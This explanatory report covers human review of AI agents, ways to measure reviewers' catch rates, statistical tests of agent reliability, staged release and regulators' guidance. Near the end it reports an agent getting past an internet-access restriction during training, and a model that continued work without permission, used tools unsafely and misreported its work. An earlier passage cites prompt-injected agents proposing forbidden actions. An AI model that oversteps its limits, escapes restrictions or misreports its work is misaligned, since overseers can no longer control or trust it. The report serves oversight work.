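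Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence is called automation bias.

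In another experiment, people oversaw an inconsistent machine better than a consistent one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people doing other tasks to catch the faults that an automated monitor missed. These people caught about a third when the monitor's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it swung between high and low, because visible unreliability kept them alert. But even at its best that monitor missed one fault in eight, so the result gives little reason to expect people to stay alert to an agent that makes one error in 100.

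People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to baggage X-rays, for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the mammograms showed one, and 30% when the researchers mixed the same images into ordinary clinical work.

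If an agent fails predictably, a reviewer can check only the kind of case it gets wrong and will find an error nearly every time. An erratic agent scatters its errors through all its work, so its reviewer sees long runs of correct proposals and may stop paying close attention.

Improving the agent makes its errors even rarer. The invented figures below show what can happen when a person reviews all 10,000 refunds an agent proposes.

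| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong refunds proposed | Stopped | Paid | Reviews per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 2% | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 83 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 125 |
| 1% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 250 |

In the third row the agent makes 60% fewer errors than in the first, but the firm pays more wrong refunds because the reviewer is less attentive. In the last row the firm is better off overall, but the reviewer catches only two in five errors, and each catch takes ten times as many reviews. The lower catch rate also raises the break-even error rate.

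### Experiments on approving agents' actions

In a recent experiment, Yan had 113 US adults who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

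The share varied widely by action. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, while seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the call, but Yan counts every action outside the assigned task as overreach, so 40% is probably too high as an estimate of mistaken approvals.

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues uses a clearer standard of error. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

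People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect, and the time they spent was a better one. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference is the time it takes to make the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

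A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop fits the older findings on attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

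Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, but their data don't show which explanation is right. They had no measure of the code's quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period, so the code may have improved. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, as when the command ran a set-up script that could contain anything. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

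Few developers have a second check on their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

### Fewer and better-informed approvals

To test whether fewer prompts would help, Yan had another group set standing rules before the simulated day began. Each person chose whether the assistant should act freely, ask first or never act for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action.

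Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unnecessary actions that reached them. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unnecessary actions they covered. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that reducing prompts helps only if the firm settles some decisions in advance, with fixed limits that a tired reviewer can't waive.

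The other approach is to show reviewers more useful information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, a user asked an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent proposed sending an innocently named file that contained the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so the problem lay in an earlier step. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

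| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

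Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Reorganising the log improved results by about eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point improvement to a four-point decline. The analysis was exploratory, and hidden instructions planted by an attacker had caused the unsafe proposals. Reviewers face a similar task when an ordinary mistake several steps earlier leads to an unsafe proposal, but the rates could differ.

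Better screens also slow reviewers down and lead them to reject more safe actions. If the rates for the simplest and best screens applied to 1,000 proposals, of which 5% were unsafe, reviewers using the best screen would let through 12 unsafe actions instead of 28. They would also wrongly reject about 135 safe ones instead of 79 and spend nearly five more hours on the work. Reviewers would probably miss more unsafe actions than these figures suggest, because half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, rather than 5%.

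Hossain and colleagues tested software that checked proposals against the same records and blocked violations itself. It reduced one agent's share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. A firm that can state its limits precisely may therefore do better enforcing them in software than explaining them to reviewers.

More explanation can also mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several ways of summarising an agent's work in three studies, each with 12 participants. People shown a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised only 39% of wrong answers, and many who missed one said the process had looked reasonable. People given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions recognised 65%, although the questions differed. In the final study, an improved version helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when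 they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A firm that relies on reviewers needs to know how many errors they catch. It cannot learn this from its approval log, where a missed error looks the same as a correct approval. Hsu and colleagues propose that the firm occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal into the queue, with software to intercept it if the reviewer approves it. The share of these test proposals that reviewers reject gives an estimate of the catch rate. Hsu and colleagues also suggest recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, since an agent whose reviewers approve by reflex in practice has more autonomy than its settings indicate.

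They report no results for AI agents, but airports have long used the method. Security software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The mammogram study used a similar method, but without immediate feedback.

Planted errors can also help estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 50 planted refunds, a catch rate of 60%, and in the same month they reject 30 genuine errors. If they catch both kinds equally often, the agent made about 50 genuine errors and about 20 got through. The estimate is rough because, with 50 planted refunds, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%.

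The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, the firm will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. They also have to be rare, because frequent errors make reviewers more alert than usual. If an agent makes errors in 1% of proposals, planting one in every 100 would double the error rate reviewers see.

That extra alertness can itself be useful. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may account for some of that gain, and their confidence was no better calibrated afterwards.

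Other proposals have less evidence behind them. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and double-checking long runs of approvals by one person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice at the task without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's point about lost skills, and tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time. Disagreement may fall because the agent has improved or because reviewers are checking less. If reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, the agent has probably improved, but if that share also falls, they are probably checking less.

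Reviewers also need to be free to reject proposals. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that nobody will stop a process if they are penalized for it. A firm that judges its reviewers by approvals per hour penalizes rejections, because a careful rejection takes longer than clicking to approve.

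## Showing that an agent meets the required level

Even if a firm knows what error rate it can tolerate and how many mistakes its reviewers catch, it still needs evidence that its agent's error rate is low enough. An agent that handles 19 out of 20 refunds correctly could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 22%. If it handles 1,900 out of 2,000 correctly, that upper limit falls to about 5.9%.

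### A run without failures

The simplest test is to check a set number of cases and pass the agent only if every one is right. If the agent's true error rate is e and errors occur independently, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets 1% of cases wrong will get through 100 cases without an error 37% of the time, so 100 correct cases are weak evidence that an agent is any better than that. The evidence is strong only when an agent at the limit would rarely pass. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, the firm needs

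(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

For small error rates, n comes to about 3 divided by e.

| Reliability to show | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with at most one failure | Time to collect the failure-free cases at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 18 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 5 years |

Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It means that an agent that just misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the agent meets the target.

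The test also fails many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, passes the 299-case test only 22% of the time. It would need an error rate of about 0.035% to pass 90% of the time. A firm can give good agents a better chance by testing more cases and allowing a few errors. A test of 1,049 cases that allows up to five errors gives the same confidence, and the agent with the 0.5% error rate passes it 57% of the time.

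The firm has to set these numbers before it starts testing. If it runs another 299 cases after each failed test, an agent whose error rate stays at 1% has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests. Reusing the old cases is worse, because developers will have corrected the mistakes the agent made on them. For a similar reason, Chatrath and colleagues set each escalation threshold before testing it on unseen cases.

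The lower the break-even error rate, the larger the test has to be. The $40 refund has a break-even rate of 7.1%, so 41 correct refunds are enough. The $20,000 wire has a break-even rate of 0.094%, so the firm needs about 3,190 correct wires. Capping unreviewed wires at $1,000 raises that rate to 2.0% and reduces the number needed to about 150.

All these figures assume that checkers notice every error. If they catch 80% of errors, a firm needs 373 apparently correct cases, instead of 299, to show 99% reliability. If they catch 40%, it needs 748. A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in the cases. For a release test, a second person should probably check each case independently.

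### Why repeated attempts count for less

Benchmarks often run an agent many times on each task, so the total number of attempts overstates how much evidence there is about new tasks. Suppose researchers make 1,000 attempts by running an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks. If the agent tends to get the same result every time it tries a given task, the later attempts on that task add little information beyond the first.

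Survey statisticians measure this with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result of one attempt does not help to predict the next attempt at the same task, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. With N attempts in total and m attempts per task, the effective number of attempts is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.6, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 12.4, or about 81. The 1,000 attempts therefore give the researchers about as much information about new tasks as trying 81 different tasks once each. More attempts at the same 50 tasks would add little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than about 83 different tasks.

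Researchers can calculate the correlation from repeated scores, as

ρ = (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1)).

The correlation between the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task is 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails a given task, and 0 for an agent that is equally likely to pass every task. For Claude Opus 5 on Thinkingbox-Bench it is at least 0.64, so the model's 10,140 attempts at 507 tasks provide at most as much evidence as single attempts at about 770 different tasks. That is enough to estimate its 66.5% success rate to within about three points, but far too little to show 99.9% reliability, even if every attempt had succeeded.

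Counting repeated runs as separate evidence is most misleading in a test that allows no failures. An agent that passes 15 tasks 20 times each has 300 successes, one more than the 299 needed to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. But if it handles a task the same way every time, the firm has 15 independent results, which rule out only error rates above 18%. A perfect record on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would rule out only error rates above 11%.

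When a firm wants to know how reliably an agent does one particular job, each repeated attempt counts as a full test. For work that varies, a firm with a limited testing budget should test many different cases once to estimate the error rate, and repeat a smaller number of them to measure consistency.

Live cases can be correlated too, since an agent's error rate may vary from day to day. If the firm checks 200 cases on each of five days and the correlation within a day is only 0.02, the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 200 independent ones. Checking 20 cases on each of 50 days would give about as much information as 725 independent cases.

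### Error rates too low to test

Testing cannot show very low error rates, because the number of cases needed grows as the tolerated rate shrinks. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the usual shortcuts still require too much testing to demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers can fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls while programmers fix faults, but extending the curve to very low rates still takes far too much testing. They can also run several separately written versions of a program and multiply the failure rates together. That works only if the versions fail independently,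 and confirming this at very low rates requires the testing they hoped to avoid.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If someone with no prior view of a system's failure rate watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record for similar systems, adds some confidence, but not enough to make up so large a shortfall.

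The argument about separate versions also applies to agents. A firm might have a second AI model check the first, which is one of the controls that Hsu and colleagues list. If the agent makes errors in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of errors, one error in 10,000 cases gets through, provided the two models fail independently. They may well misread the same policy clause, however, and showing the combined rate directly would take the 29,956 correct cases in the table. When the tolerance is this strict, a fixed limit in the payment software is usually better, because engineers can read the code and check that no larger payment is possible.

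A team could also get more information from each run. The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts an agent's steps into types, such as planning or reading a tool's result. It counts how often each type leads to each of the others, or to final success or failure, and uses these counts to estimate the chance of success within any number of steps. On seven simulated agent systems, the estimates were within 5.3 percentage points of held-out results. That could help a team decide whether to allow more steps for an agent that succeeds 72% of the time. But an error of this size is too large to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on full records from real benchmarks.

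### From shadow running to full release

A firm can give the agent more freedom in stages to limit harm while the firm collects evidence. In the first stage, called shadow running, the agent proposes an action for each real case, but the software does not carry out any of these actions. Staff handle the cases as usual, and the firm compares their decisions with the agent's.

An agent can agree with staff and still be wrong, because both may make the same mistake. Suppose the agent and staff disagree on 60 of 1,000 refunds, and a senior colleague decides that the agent was wrong on 30 of them. If the colleague also checks 100 of the 940 refunds on which they agreed and finds one shared mistake, the best estimate is about nine shared mistakes among the 940, which brings the agent's total to 39 errors, or 3.9%. That estimate is rough, because one mistake in a sample of 100 is consistent with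 anything from almost no shared mistakes to about 50.

Shadow running suits single decisions better than conversations. In a conversation, the customer replies to the member of staff, so the firm never learns how the customer would have answered the agent's question. Chatrath and colleagues describe a similar limit in testing review policies. Researchers can test a policy on saved runs if the reviewer sees only the finished result, but they need new runs if the reviewer can step in partway, because that changes the agent's later steps.

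If the agent passes the shadow test, the shop might let it propose refunds for staff to approve, and then let it issue refunds of up to $40 on its own, with a limit of 20 a day. Staff check each one afterwards. The shop can lose at most $800 a day. At 20 refunds a day, it has 300 checked refunds after 15 working days, enough to show 99% reliability if all are correct. Larger refunds may involve different products and more disputes, so the shop should collect separate evidence on them before raising the limit to $100.

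A firm should also base an agent's hourly cap on how long its staff take to stop it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI training run in September 2026 in which an agent got past a restriction on internet access. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent issuing 200 refunds an hour would issue about 500 in those two and a half hours.

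After full release, the firm keeps checking a random sample, including conversations in which the agent refused a request. It also needs a rule for when to act on the results. If staff check 100 cases a week and return the agent to full approval whenever they find three or more errors, an agent with a 1% error rate will trigger the rule in about 8% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 5%, the agent will trigger it in 88% of weeks, but at 2% it will do so in only 32%. A sample this small catches sudden faults well but often misses a slow decline, so the firm should also add up the results over several months.

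Old evidence may no longer apply after a change to the model, tools or instructions. Hsu and colleagues would require fresh evidence when an agent is allowed to take a more consequential kind of action, loses an important control, moves to a new kind of work, or changes model in a way that could affect the behaviour that was tested. Smaller changes might need only a partial retest. The firm can reduce the work of retesting by running saved cases through the old and new versions, without carrying out any actions, and checking only the cases where the proposed actions differ. It should also run the old version twice, because an inconsistent agent will propose different actions between runs even when nothing has changed.

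### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a document for each agent called the Agent Reliability Profile. Its central claim is that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated kind of work, for stated types of action and under stated controls. Each part can turn out to be false. For example, the part about actions is false if the agent's account has permission to do something that the Profile excludes.

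They define five autonomy tiers by what the agent does and what happens when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | The person is already doing the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person carries on |
| T2 | Works through a whole task, with a person approving every material action | The person carries on |
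| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or a set trigger applies | A person takes over when the agent asks |
| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

A support agent corresponds to T2 if a human must approve every refund, and roughly to T3 if a human must approve only refunds above $100. An agent that issues refunds without prior review would count as T4 only if software blocked anything outside its limits. If nobody has specified those limits, the agent is "unprofiled", which means the firm can make no claim about its reliability. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

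The twelve classes of action run roughly from harmless to hard to contain:

- reading data, and analysing it
- drafting for a person, and recommending a decision
- writing internal records, and committing internal changes such as closing a case
- communicating with people outside the firm
- making limited transactions, such as blocking a card
- moving funds, and filing reports with regulators
- changing access rights or live infrastructure
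- creating other agents or passing credentials to them.

Each Profile lists the permitted and prohibited classes. In one example, a T2 coding agent may read and write code, run tests and open a pull request, but may not merge or release code or change access rights. One of its floors, or pass-or-fail conditions, is that it never attempts a catastrophic action during the tests.

Assurance has three levels. At Level 1, the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A firm can reach different levels for different parts of the claim, but the headline level is the lowest of them. Strong evidence about permitted actions therefore cannot hide a lack of evidence about human approval.

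The Profile does not specify how many test runs are enough. Hsu and colleagues list that as an open research question, along with how to tell from approval logs whether someone has reviewed a decision carefully. At Level 2, a firm can claim that no critical control failed under the conditions it tested. If it ran 100 independent tests without a critical control failure, it can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A reader therefore needs the number of runs and the number of different cases next to every such claim.

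The working draft, dated September 2026, contains no field results. The first planned step is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Firms would later produce Profiles for real agents and learn whether the results justify the cost.

### Regulators, auditors and insurers

US banking regulators do not set a numerical standard for agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. The footnote describes such AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves the controls to each bank's own risk management.

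The guidance is not enforceable, and even for the models it covers, each bank sets its own performance thresholds. Its principles could still be useful for agents. Banks should generally validate a model before first use and then compare its outputs with real outcomes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validating it, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, much as in a staged release.

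One of the other two agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said in its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November it issued a framework for examiners that does cover agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework covers permissions, human approval of consequential decisions, records and the ability to suspend an agent, but adds no new requirements. It also points out that suppliers may change the underlying model without changing the bank's contract. A bank that relies on old test results therefore needs its contract to require notice of such changes.

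Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that oversight is meant to increase with the possible consequences, and that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say US regulators are already asking how banks limit agents, approve their actions and shut them down, but it reports no questions about error rates.

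The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has asked for advice on how examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A staged release might help with this. A written error limit, a cap on losses and a record of checked cases would be reasonable evidence that an experiment is controlled.

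The general AI standards do not set a required level of reliability either. Hsu and colleagues note that the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains no metric or threshold. Certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and is not evidence of how any particular agent behaves.

Financial auditors already use the zero-failure calculation. To conclude with 95% confidence that staff skipped a control, such as a second signature, on fewer than 5% of payments, an auditor typically checks 59 payments and must find that staff applied the control to all of them. The auditing standard doesn't set the 5% limit, which is the auditor's judgement of what is tolerable. An auditor relying on an agent's approvals could use the same method, but 59 correct cases would be far too few for wire transfers with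 a break-even rate of 0.094%.

Insurers do not seem to have published an error rate that an agent must meet to qualify for cover. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, though the starting number was probably very small. A firm should therefore check whether its policy covers an agent's mistakes before it leaves those losses out of its break-even calculation.

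### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers make their own release decisions before any firm tests an agent. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reported that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

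OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have rested at least partly on a comparison with the previous model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. Press accounts give no error rates or pass marks, so other firms cannot tell how far short the model fell or apply the same standard.

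Ordinary office work would be affected if an agent exceeded its authority without asking or misreported what it had done. Escalation often depends on the agent asking first, and reviewers often rely on its account of its work. A firm can test whether an agent asks by giving it cases just outside its permissions and counting how often it stops. The firm can test whether the account is accurate by comparing it with the log of the agent's tool calls.

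Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. An upgrade could therefore raise an agent's success rate but make it less likely to stop and ask, and a retest that measured only completed tasks would count the upgrade as an improvement.
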